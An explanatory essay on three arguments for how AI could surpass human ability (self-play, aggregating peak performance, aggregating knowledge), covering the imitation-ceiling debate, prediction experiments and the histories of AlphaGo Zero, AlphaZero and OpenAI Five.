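# Self-play, aggregation of peak performance and aggregation of knowledge as routes to superhuman AI

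## The three arguments and what "superhuman" means

An AI system is superhuman at a task when it does the task better than people do. Computers passed the best human players at chess in 1997 and at Go in 2016. Most AI systems in wide use today are language models, which first learn from text that people wrote. Many people conclude that a system that learns by imitating people can never do better than the people it imitates, a supposed limit called the imitation ceiling.

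There are three arguments that AI can become superhuman. A system can learn by playing against copies of itself (self-play). It can train on verified answers to hard problems until it routinely does what people manage only at their best (aggregation of peak performance). It can also hold, and sometimes combine, knowledge that is spread across many people (aggregation of knowledge).

OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), a post about a program that plays the video game Dota 2, stated that systems trained on examples "can only be as good as their training datasets". In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton argued that imitation alone probably cannot produce superhuman ability in many important subjects, because new theorems and technologies go beyond what people have written down. Both texts apply this limit to imitation alone, and both recommend overcoming it by letting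 the system generate its own experience.

Others deny that even pure imitation limits a model to human-level ability. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, disputed this limit when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised it. He argued that a model that predicts people well enough must have captured what lies behind their words, and could then extrapolate to a person wiser than any in its data. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, on the companion website to If Anyone Builds It, a book on AI risk, finds no theoretical obstacle to a system surpassing its teachers. It treats whether present designs, training methods and data are good enough to achieve this as a separate question.

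Forecasts of AI progress depend on whether human data cap a system at human level. If they do, progress should slow as systems approach that level, and a forecaster cannot simply extend a trend measured below it. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, expects a milder version of this, in which progress slows above the level of the best human experts but does not stop. Companies now improve training data largely by drawing on human experts, and above that level AI would have to produce the better data itself. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) predicts that models will come to resemble each other as they grow, because they all approach the same fixed body of human text. The paper leaves open whether this prediction holds when models learn by reinforcement or from data they generated themselves.

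### How these systems learn

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that a person actually wrote slightly more likely. It does this by reducing a penalty of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to that token. A model with only this training is called a base model. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so if three writers in four get some fact wrong, the base model with the lowest penalty gives the wrong version a probability of 75%.

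Software generates text by repeatedly picking a token according to the probabilities and adding it to the text. The temperature, $T$, controls how random the picks are. The software raises each probability to the power $1/T$, then rescales the results to add up to one. If three answers have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, these stay the same at $T = 1$ and become about 78%, 20% and 2% at $T = 0.5$. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of the leading answer approaches 100%. When the probabilities reflect how often people give each answer, a low temperature therefore favors the most common answer, which helps if people make different mistakes but not if most make the same one, in which case it makes the error more likely.

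Developers then train the base model further, and part of this training is still imitation. Tom Cunningham points out in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) that when paid writers compose sample answers, the model learns to predict those writers instead of the wider internet.

In reinforcement learning, the system tries an action and receives a number as its reward, and training makes actions that earned high rewards more likely. If human raters supply the reward, the system may come to write better than people can, because people often recognise good work that they could not have produced. But it cannot discover a strategy whose merit the raters fail to see, and Silver and Sutton think this usually puts a hard ceiling on performance.

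The rater is replaced by a verifier, which is anything that can distinguish a right output from a wrong one, such as the rules of a game, an answer key, software tests, or a program that checks proofs line by line. A verifier doesn't need to be able to find the answer itself. A sudoku may take an hour to solve but a minute to check, and this difference makes it possible to train on checked answers.

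### The argument from self-play

1. In a game with fixed rules, the rules alone decide who won.
2. A system that plays copies of itself can produce as many games as its computers allow, against an opponent that improves as fast as it does.
3. Training on the results makes winning moves more likely, so each round of play starts from a stronger player.
4. No step refers to how well people play.

Therefore nothing in the process makes it stop at the level of the best human.

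Go is the standard example of self-play. Two players place stones on a board to surround territory, and a count at the end decides the winner. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, a program given only the rules. After three days of self-play, it won 100 games to 0 against the earlier version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

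The argument concludes only that human level is not itself a barrier. Self-play could still stall below or above that level for some other reason. Outside games, the premise about the rules is the most open to doubt, because self-play without an outside signal has no advantage over imitation. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) shows this for a family of methods in which a language model plays against itself to reproduce a fixed set of sample answers. Mathematically, these methods reduce the distance between the model's outputs and the samples, so they are a form of imitation, and the samples limit how good the model can become.

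### The argument from peak performance

1. On hard problems people succeed only sometimes: the best of them, on a good day, after long effort.
2. For some of these problems, checking an answer is much easier than finding one.
3. A developer can therefore collect the successes, whether people or the system itself produced them, and discard the failures.
4. Training on the successes makes the methods behind them more likely.

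The system's ordinary performance can therefore approach the best its sources ever achieved, which is better than any one source's ordinary performance.

At the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school pupils, a strong contestant may find a brilliant solution to one problem and waste two hours on another. A system trained only on the brilliant solutions has no examples of the wasted hours to copy. AlphaProof, the first program to reach the standard of an olympiad medal, went beyond human examples. According to Silver and Sutton, it started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more by trial and error with a proof checker.

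By itself, aggregating peak performance gets a system only to the human peak. To pass it, the system must also solve problems beyond those in its original data and train on its own checked solutions. This resembles self-play, with the checker in place of the game's rules, and it has the same weakness where results are hard to check. Some people are exceptionally good at choosing research questions or running companies, but nobody can quickly tell good decisions from lucky ones in these areas, and sometimes even a decade is not long enough.

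### The argument from aggregated knowledge

1. Each person has time to learn only a small part of what people collectively know.
2. People mostly write about what they know.
3. A model that learns to predict all this writing learns to answer each question as the people who write about it would.

Therefore one system can answer well across more fields than any person can. If some problems require knowledge that is spread across several people, and the system can combine that knowledge, it can also solve problems that no one person can.

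A chatbot that has learned both law and cryptography could answer questions that an expert in only one of them might miss. For example, a hospital replaces each patient's national identity number with a scrambled code and asks whether European data-protection law still counts the records as personal data. A lawyer knows that they count if someone could reasonably work out who the patients are. A cryptographer knows that if only a billion identity numbers exist and the scrambling uses no secret key, an ordinary computer can scramble all of them and match the codes. Together, these facts show that the records are still personal data.

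Some people do know both fields, but the argument gets stronger as more fields are included, because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of experts who could cover them. Its second premise is fragile because it depends on people writing about subjects they understand, which Cunningham observes is largely why language models do well. On subjects where the people who write the most are the least accurate, such as conspiracy theories, a model that predicts their writing reproduces their errors. The argument also assumes that a model that has learned two facts will combine them, which only experiments can test.

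### Four standards of "superhuman"

Claims that a system "beats humans" often don't specify which humans. Cunningham distinguishes four standards. Let $a$ be the correct answer to a question, $\bar{a}$ the system's answer and $\hat{a}_i$ the answer of person $i$ out of $m$ people. $E$ is the average over all questions, and squaring the errors gives large ones more weight.

- Weak, better than people's average score: $E[(a-\bar{a})^2] \le \frac{1}{m}\sum_i E[(a-\hat{a}_i)^2]$
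- Medium, better than people's averaged answer: $E[(a-\bar{a})^2] \le E[(a-\frac{1}{m}\sum_i \hat{a}_i)^2]$
- Strong, better than the best single person: $E[(a-\bar{a})^2] \le \min_i E[(a-\hat{a}_i)^2]$
- Super-strong, better than the best person on each question: $E[(a-\bar{a})^2] \le E[\min_i (a-\hat{a}_i)^2]$

An invented example shows how they differ. Three people and a system each estimate four quantities, and the table shows how far each answer is above or below the truth.

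| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | +4 | +4 | −2 | 9 |
| Ben | +4 | 0 | −4 | +4 | 12 |
| Cem | +2 | +2 | 0 | +4 | 6 |
| Average of the three answers | +2 | +2 | 0 | +2 | 3 |
| Best answer to each question | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| System | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 | 4 |

The system scores 4, so it meets the weak standard, because the three people's average score is 9, and the strong standard, because the best person, Cem, scores 6. It fails the medium standard (3) and the super-strong standard (1). A journalist could truthfully report either that the system beat every person in the test or that it lost to the three people's pooled guesses.

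The order of the standards can also change. Suppose Ben had missed question 3 by +4 and Ana question 4 by +2, the same distances as before but on the other side of the truth. Their own scores stay the same, but the errors no longer cancel, and the averaged answer gets worse, from 3 to about 6.6. Cem alone now beats the group. So Cunningham says nobody can rank the medium and strong standards in general. The same goes for medium and super-strong, because two people who miss by equal amounts on opposite sides average out to the exact truth.

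The bottom rows are relevant to the argument from aggregated knowledge. A system that gave Ana's answer to questions 1 and 4, Ben's to question 2 and Cem's to question 3 would score 1, far better than any of the three people. But it would only match the best of their answers to each question. To score below 1, it would need a better answer to question 4 than any of them gave. Cunningham, who derives five mechanisms by which an imitator can beat people, regards super-strong as the interesting standard and thinks imitation can easily meet the other three.

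Forecasting contests show that the standards can give different results. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap well within chance, so the two teams were about level. Yet four of the ten professionals, ranked individually, beat every individual bot. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports the first AI system to rank above the median forecast of a group of superforecasters (people with exceptional records of prediction) on questions from prediction markets. That is close to the medium standard, but it doesn't show how the system compares with the best superforecaster.

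Some tests cannot measure superhuman skill. If the people who labelled the photographs in an image test mistook a wolf for a dog, a system that correctly answers "wolf" loses a point. Cunningham proposes taking new photographs of known animals, so that the correct label does not depend on anyone's judgement of the picture.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

A theorem can establish that an imitator may outscore its sources under stated conditions, but not whether real training data meet those conditions. Game-playing systems allow the cleanest comparison, since programs and champions can play each other, but every game has a perfect verifier. In controlled training experiments, researchers fix the skill of every source in advance, so they can tell whether a model has surpassed all of them, but the models are usually small and the tasks narrow.

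An olympiad gives people and machines the same new problems, so it compares a system with the best single contestant on problems that somebody already knows how to solve. A proof of an open problem goes further, because the system has outperformed everyone on that question. Judging whether it would do so again requires knowing how many other problems it tried and failed to solve, and failed attempts are seldom published. Cases from science can show a system combining facts from separate fields, but it is hard to prove that nobody had combined them before.

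Tests on work that is hard to check give the most direct evidence of whether success in chess and mathematics carries over to open-ended work. They are also the least exact, because the scores usually come from human judges, who may not recognise work better than their own. Forecasts are a different kind of evidence, because they describe what would follow if the arguments hold, and only later events can test them.

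## Theory: does learning to predict people cap a system at their level?

A base model's penalty falls whenever the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. The penalty doesn't depend on the author's ability, so it can keep falling after the model has become as capable as the author. People who argue that prediction doesn't cap a model at human level rely mainly on this point, and they support it with examples of text that a person can easily write but could not have predicted.

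### Text that is easier to write than to predict

The internet contains many games between chess engines, programs that play far better than any person. To predict the moves in these games reliably, a model would have to choose moves about as well as the engines do.

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, imagines a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. The person writing a line can pick 89 and 97 and multiply them to get 8,633. A model that reads from left to right has to factor 8,633 to predict the primes. If the primes have hundreds of digits, a computer can still multiply them instantly, but factoring the product is so hard that much of modern encryption relies on that difficulty.

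The website of If Anyone Builds It, a book that Yudkowsky co-wrote, uses the example of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who recorded the positions of the planets in the late 1500s but never found the laws behind them. Johannes Kepler later used the records to show that planets move in ellipses. If a model had only texts from before 1602 and had to predict each entry in Brahe's journal, training would reinforce whatever helped it work out exactly when Mars would appear to reverse direction in the sky, including any laws that Brahe had missed. (Models trained only on text up to a past date now exist, and a later section covers them.) *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a 2026 newsletter post, applies the same reasoning to doctors who write case histories of a disease they don't understand. The model has to predict a fever that the doctors only have to record after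 it develops.

In all these cases the author didn't need the skill, because they started with the answer or got it from the world. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) quotes Sutskever's example of a murder mystery. The novelist can choose the murderer first and then invent the clues, but a model that predicts the name in the last chapter must infer it from the clues.

Yudkowsky extends the argument to human mistakes. If an actor playing you can predict exactly which mistakes you will make, the actor will make them on stage without being as error-prone as you are. By the same logic, a model could produce output that looks human while having greater abilities, and simply asking it a question might not reveal them.

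### Whether training finds the skill

The examples show that superhuman skill would lower the penalty, but not that training would produce it. Yudkowsky concedes that language models will obviously not learn to factor large numbers.

In a comment on the post, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit agreed that the task has no human ceiling but objected to inferring from this what models will learn. Some people try to predict winning lottery numbers, and a perfect method would make them rich, but this tells us almost nothing about what those people can do. A model has limited computing power and has to use it where it helps most. Kulveit argued that the most efficient way to predict a person's systematic mistakes is often to copy the process that causes them, and that predicting random mistakes is like predicting the lottery. Lists of prime products are also so rare on the internet that mastering them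 would barely change a model's average penalty.

Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, made a related point with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But a player can ignore the encrypted message and still win a third of the time, which is not impressive.

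Christiano also asked where a model's useful ability comes from. A model can predict directly how a news story will turn out, or it can predict what a person would write while reasoning step by step about the outcome. If the second method works better, some of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning. Christiano expected models to become much smarter than people in the limit, but thought AI would transform society well before then. Only experiments can therefore settle how much models depend on human reasoning in the meantime.

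Reviewers of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* later disagreed about whether its reasoning was valid. Its defenders read it as claiming only that the training objective keeps rewarding improvement beyond human level, which Kulveit had never denied. One reviewer added that the question had little practical importance by 2024, because developers no longer trained models on prediction alone.

In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) measured how well people predict the next token, the task language models are trained on. Sixty participants made 18,530 guesses on passages from the web, and 29% were right. GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, scored 56% on the same text, and a model less than a thousandth of its size beat every participant. Practice didn't seem to help, since the seven people who made more than 500 guesses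 all scored between 26% and 32%. Some of the gap may come from people's unfamiliarity with tokens, since it shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole words. Even so, the small models were superhuman at prediction but far worse than people at answering questions or writing code. A model can therefore pass human level on its training task by learning a great deal about which words tend to follow which, without passing it on the tasks people care about.

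Finzi and colleagues tested whether a model can learn an inference that the source of its data never made. They started with a random row of 32 zeros and ones and updated it four times using Rule 30, which sets each cell's new value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. The model saw the starting row with some of the bits removed and had to predict the final row. A short program can produce this data, but predicting it well requires working out which hidden bits fit the part of the final row already seen. The models learned to do this and reached the lowest possible prediction loss. But the computing power they needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden bits, as it would if they were checking every possibility, of which there are 1,024 for ten hidden bits and about a trillion for forty.

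In a second experiment, each sequence came from a process in which the current symbol sets the probabilities for the next one. The researchers gave the model some of these probabilities and hid the rest. The model learned to estimate the hidden ones from the symbols it had already seen, which the program generating the data never did, and its penalty again approached the theoretical minimum. This estimation method takes little compute. So the prediction argument is most convincing where such a method can infer what the author knew or copied, and weakest for problems like factoring, where no such method is known.

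### Human games and superhuman play

The problem is clear in board games, because a record of human games contains no superhuman moves to copy. A commenter, titotal, asked Yudkowsky to imagine an advanced model trained on every chess game between humans and none involving computers. The model would need a brilliant understanding of chess to predict the world champion's moves, but it would be learning to play as humans do, and titotal expected Stockfish, a leading chess engine, to beat it easily.

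Tom Shlomi replied that the order of the text matters. If the training data give the winner before the moves, the model learns what winning games look like, and a user can start a new game by stating that White wins. A good enough predictor might then play better than any person in the data. titotal agreed that such a model might beat the best human but doubted it could come close to engines, which are designed to win.

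Finzi and colleagues found some support for the idea that the order of information in training data matters. They trained models on chess games with the final position placed either before or after the moves. When the position came first, the models had to work out how the game could have reached it. This made the data harder to predict, but the models also learned more structure from it, by the researchers' measure. The difference disappeared when the models had little computing power.

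The same dispute exists about Go. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, became superhuman using only the rules and self-play. Sceptics would be surprised if a model trained repeatedly on human games from before 2014 ever became as strong. Others think it could become superhuman with a little extra tuning if it had an unlimited supply of new games at the same human level, because it would learn every pattern that any of the players knew. These predictions are compatible, since the first is about repeating a limited set of games and the second is about endless new ones. Neither has been decisively tested, and the second requires more games than people have played, as well as some training beyond imitation.

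### Models trained on planetary orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, ran an experiment much like the Brahe example. They simulated ten million solar systems and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals, which came to 20 billion tokens. They then trained a model with 109 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) to predict the next position. Its predictions for solar systems outside its training data were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

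The researchers then tested whether the model had learned Newton's mechanics, in which the masses, relative positions and velocities of the bodies determine what happens next. A model that had learned this should quickly pick up new tasks based on those quantities. For each of 100 such tasks, they briefly retrained the model on small sets of examples. The retrained model often gave similar answers for very different physical situations, and different answers for very similar ones.

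They also retrained it to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them. A program then searched for the formula that best matched the model's predictions. It found a different, incorrect formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't include the distance. When the researchers gave a comparison system the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

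Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest why. They took a model trained on lists of moves and retrained it to reconstruct the board. It often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The model had kept roughly what it needed to predict the next move.

MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* quotes Vafa saying that even for basic mechanics "there seems to be a long way to go". But Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure of Vafa and colleagues' model to its design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. The model started training with no information about which bins were close together in space, and it never fully learned this. Without accurate distances, it could hardly learn a law that depends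 on them.

Liu and colleagues gave their models the coordinates as ordinary numbers. At first, small errors built up as a model predicted from its own earlier predictions, until the planet fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the positions during training largely fixed this. What the models learned then depended on how many past positions they could see:

| Past positions visible | Fit to the shape of the ellipse ($R^2$) | Fit to the gravitational force ($R^2$) |
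|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

The numbers show how accurately the researchers could read each quantity from the model's internal activity. The model with 100 positions fitted an ellipse and continued it, as Kepler might have. The model with only two, which are enough to give a planet's position and velocity, computed the force, as in Newton's theory. The model that used ellipses predicted more accurately, so in this case better prediction did not come from using the deeper law.

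This result is more encouraging for the Brahe example than the first study. A model trained only to predict positions represented the ellipses, which Brahe never discovered. However, the simulation made this much easier by placing the sun at the centre, while Brahe saw Mars from a moving Earth. The model also never output a law, and the researchers knew which quantities to look for inside it, which someone searching for an unknown law would not know.

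### Five ways an imitator can beat people

The prediction argument concerns what a perfect predictor would need, while Cunningham asks how an ordinary imitator could beat the people it learned from, using curve-fitting as an analogy. Each point on a horizontal line represents a question, such as how high the ground is at one place on a map, and the height of a curve above that point is the true answer. A person learns the answers at a few points and draws a smooth curve through them to guess the rest. The computer receives only what people write down and fits its own curve to that. Its curve can be better than theirs for five reasons.

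People give inconsistent answers, so their points scatter around the curve. A computer that fits the middle of the scatter removes much of this noise. Later work on transcendence proves the conditions under which this lets a model outscore all its sources.

**Specialisation.** One person knows the left side of the map and another knows the right. If each writes mainly about the side they know, the computer's curve is accurate on both sides.

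Between the two areas, the computer can interpolate from points on both sides and make a better guess than either person, who has points on only one side.

A **prior** is an expectation about the curve's likely shape. If the real curve rises and falls in a regular cycle, a computer that readily fits cycles can find one that people missed in the same points. Cunningham notes that the wording of the prompt would then matter. A model asked where Venus will be on a certain date might answer as an astronomer of the time would, but if asked to complete a sentence reporting where Venus *was observed*, it might use the better pattern it had found.

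People often have tacit knowledge that lets them judge things they cannot explain or produce. For example, someone might be able to tell the height of any point they are shown, but not where the highest point is. A computer that has learned those judgements can search through all of them for the maximum, and it could search for the most persuasive version of a text in the same way.

Cunningham thinks that noise and specialisation can easily meet the weak, medium and strong standards, but that the super-strong standard requires one of the other three mechanisms.

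| Mechanism | Standards it can reach | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Weak and medium, sometimes strong | People's errors differ and partly cancel |
| Specialisation | Weak, medium and strong | People write mainly about what they know |
| Interpolation | All four | The separate pieces of knowledge fit together |
| Priors | All four | The computer's expectations suit the world better |
| Tacit knowledge | All four | A search makes use of the learned judgements |

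When people's errors cancel, the average of their answers can be more accurate than any one person's answer to a single question. Over many questions, though, the average usually does worse than taking the closest answer to each. If two people's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of their guesses has a mean squared error of 0.50, compared with about 0.36 for the closer guess.

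An example based on Cunningham's mathematical model shows how interpolation can do better. The hidden numbers are 10, 3 and 2. Each question gives every number a plus or minus sign, and the answer is the total.

- Dora has seen that 10 + 3 + 2 = 15 and 10 − 3 + 2 = 9. She can work out that the second number is 3, but knows only that the other two add up to 12.
- Emil has seen that 10 + 3 + 2 = 15 and 10 + 3 − 2 = 11. He can work out that the third number is 2, but knows only that the other two add up to 13.

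Neither Dora nor Emil can be sure of 10 − 3 − 2. If they split the unknown sums evenly, which is the best guess in Cunningham's model, Dora answers −3 and Emil answers −2. A computer that has seen both sets of answers can work out all three numbers and give the correct answer, 5.

The advantage disappears if Dora and Emil also write down their guesses to every other question. Cunningham conjectures that the computer would learn the average of their beliefs, here 6.25, 4.75 and 4 for the three numbers. It would answer −2.5 to the new question and 5.5 to the one whose answer Dora knew was 9. The computer can also do worse than people if they write down only part of what they have seen.

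Evidence for the three stronger mechanisms was weak when Cunningham wrote in 2023. One example of interpolation was that GPT-3 answered questions fairly well in Catalan, which made up only 0.02% of its training text. But most Catalan speakers also read Spanish, so this hardly shows that it could answer questions nobody else could. For priors, research since the 1950s had found that simple statistical formulas beat experts at clinical judgements based on a few facts, but Cunningham knew of no clear case involving a language model. For tacit knowledge, people preferred a model's summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time, though the writers may not have been aiming for what the judges wanted. The model had also trained on human ratings, so its success was not due to imitation alone.

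## Game-playing systems: what self-play achieved and where it fell short

Self-play is nearly as old as AI research. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a program that played checkers by looking a few moves ahead and scoring the positions it reached. The score was a weighted sum of features Samuel chose, such as how many pieces each side had. To find good weights, the program played against a copy of itself. One side adjusted its weights as it played while the other kept them fixed, and when the adjusting side won, the other adopted its weights. In 1959 Samuel reported that eight to ten hours of play could make a program better at checkers than the person who wrote it. But Samuel was not a champion, and later versions of the program still lost to the best players.

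Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, came much closer to the human peak with TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from 1992. A neural network estimated the chance of winning from each position. After every move, training shifted the estimate for the previous position towards the estimate for the new one. At the end of the game, it shifted the last estimate towards the actual result. After 1.5 million games against itself, one version lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point over 40 games. Many researchers think the dice helped, because they forced the program into positions it would never have chosen.

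Over the next two decades, self-play also helped produce strong programs for games such as Othello and Scrabble, but it did much less well at Go, where two early self-play programs that Silver and colleagues describe reached only a weak amateur level. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, relied instead on very fast search and a scoring formula that grandmasters had helped design.

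AlphaGo, from the AI laboratory DeepMind, learned from both human games and self-play. One network learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved by playing against itself, and a second learned to predict who would win those games. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. A stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016. *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, from If Anyone Builds It, points out that people could still object that AlphaGo had only applied human skill more consistently than humans do. That objection does not apply to AlphaGo Zero, which had no human games to learn from.

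### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo Zero has one neural network and a search procedure. The network takes a board position and the moves leading up to it, and produces two outputs. One, $\mathbf{p}$, gives a probability for each possible move. The other, $v$, estimates the result for the player whose turn it is, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. At the start the network's numbers are random, so its first games are too. Training then repeats these steps:

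1. The network proposes moves for the current position by giving each a probability.
2. The search tries out 1,600 continuations, using the network to choose which moves to explore and to evaluate the positions they lead to.
3. The program picks its move according to how often the search visited each option. These shares of visits are $\boldsymbol{\pi}$.
4. The game continues in this way until it ends, and the rules give the result, $z$, which is +1 or −1.
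5. Training adjusts the network so that $\mathbf{p}$ moves closer to $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and $v$ moves closer to $z$.
6. The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over and generates the next 25,000 games.

Within the search, the program always follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + k\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

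where $s$ is the position, $Q$ is the average evaluation of the positions reached through that move, $P$ is the probability the network gave it, and $N$ is how often the search has tried it. The constant $k$ controls how much the search explores. At first the second part dominates, so the search follows the network's preferences. As a move's visit count grows, that part shrinks and the evaluations matter more. A move the network underrated can therefore end up with most of the visits.

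The penalty that training reduces is

$$l = (z-v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's internal numbers, and the last term keeps them small so that the network doesn't just memorise games. Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and rates the position as slightly favourable, with $v = 0.2$. The search gives the second move 80% of its visits and the others 10% each, and the player goes on to lose. The first term is then $(-1-0.2)^2 = 1.44$ and the second is about 1.19. If the network's probabilities had matched the search's visit shares exactly, the second term would have been about 0.64, its minimum. Training therefore makes the second move more likely next time and lowers the evaluation of similar positions.

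The second term has the same form as the penalty for a language model, so part of this loop is imitation. But the network imitates its own play combined with a search, which usually chooses much stronger moves than the network does alone. Once the network has caught up, the same search produces even better moves. Go has no dice, so the researchers added variety by choosing the first 30 moves of each game at random, in proportion to how often the search had visited them, and by mixing noise into the network's probabilities.

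The first run produced 4.9 million games in three days, and after 36 hours the program had overtaken the version that beat Lee Sedol. A second run with a larger network produced 29 million games in 40 days. Silver and colleagues then compared several programs on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | 5,185 |
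| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network was slightly weaker than the program that beat the European champion. Search added more than 2,100 Elo points. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. So most of the superhuman margin came from combining the network with search.

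AlphaGo Master used almost the same method as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and had some hand-designed features. It beat top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017, so starting from human games hadn't limited it to human level. AlphaGo Zero still beat it 89 games to 11.

The researchers also trained an identical network only to predict the moves in a collection of human expert games. It predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within its own first 24 hours of training. This supports the sceptics in the dispute about human Go games described earlier, at least for a limited collection of games.

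### Chess, shogi and Dota 2

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a more general version of AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero used the same settings for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), apart from the amount of noise, and trained a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero with showing for the first time that one program design could be both general and strong. Its opponents in chess and shogi, Stockfish and Elmo, were champion programs that relied on decades of human expertise in their game.

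| Game | Self-play games in the first run | Training time | Opponent | First match, 100 games | Later match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | won 91.2% |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero | 60 wins, 40 losses | won 61%, after 13 days of training |

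Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) report the later results in *AlphaZero*. AlphaZero also won matches against a newer version of Stockfish and a version with a strong library of openings. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, so it didn't win by calculating more. Stockfish was already far better than any person, so AlphaZero surpassed both peak human performance and the best program built from human chess knowledge.

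During those nine hours, 5,000 specialised chips played the training games at the same time. One chip would have needed about five years.

In board games, both players see everything and choose from a few dozen or a few hundred moves. Dota 2 is much more complicated. Two teams of five try to destroy each other's base on a map they can only partly see, and a game lasts about 45 minutes. In 2017 OpenAI built a program for a one-against-one version. In early July it barely won its first game against a semi-professional tester. A month later it beat a top professional 10–0 and then the best one-on-one player 6–0. During training it started to sacrifice health early on, which drew copies of itself into reckless attacks, and it learned to counter this trick through further self-play.

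*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the full five-player system, OpenAI Five. It trained over ten months and made about 20,000 decisions in each game. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, OG, in both games of a best-of-three match. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. This counts the 3,140 games that people abandoned as wins for the program, but it still won about 99% of the rest.

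OpenAI Five could play only 17 of Dota 2's 117 characters, and a few items were not allowed. People wrote fixed rules for which items it should buy. Wins alone were too rare a signal, so the researchers used their knowledge of the game to add smaller rewards for things like collecting resources. OpenAI Five learned without copying human games, but it had more human help than AlphaZero did.

### What the loop needs

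Silver and colleagues list the knowledge AlphaZero was given about a game before training, and most of it is the rules. The search uses them to work out the position after each simulated move, and an error there would spoil every later step. MuZero, DeepMind's next program, learned to predict the consequences of its moves, so it could search without being given the rules. It still needed a real game to practise on and to provide the result.

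Self-play also requires games that can be played quickly and in large numbers. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in training, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 12,000 years. Software can play that many in hours, but no company can run its business 44 million times to see which strategy works. A simulated company is useful only if its simulated customers behave like real ones.

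Self-play needs a clear result for each game, which even Go doesn't automatically provide. People usually stop playing when both sides agree on who controls what, which may leave some borders unfinished. A program playing at random never reaches such an agreement. In training, the researchers therefore used a stricter scoring method that can score any final position. They scored the actual matches by ordinary Chinese rules.

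Finally, the opponent has to improve as the learner does. A beginner loses every game against a champion, so the results don't help it tell better moves from worse ones, as they would if it played another beginner and won about half its games. Playing against a copy automatically keeps the match even at every level, which is the main advantage of self-play over practising against a fixed opponent.

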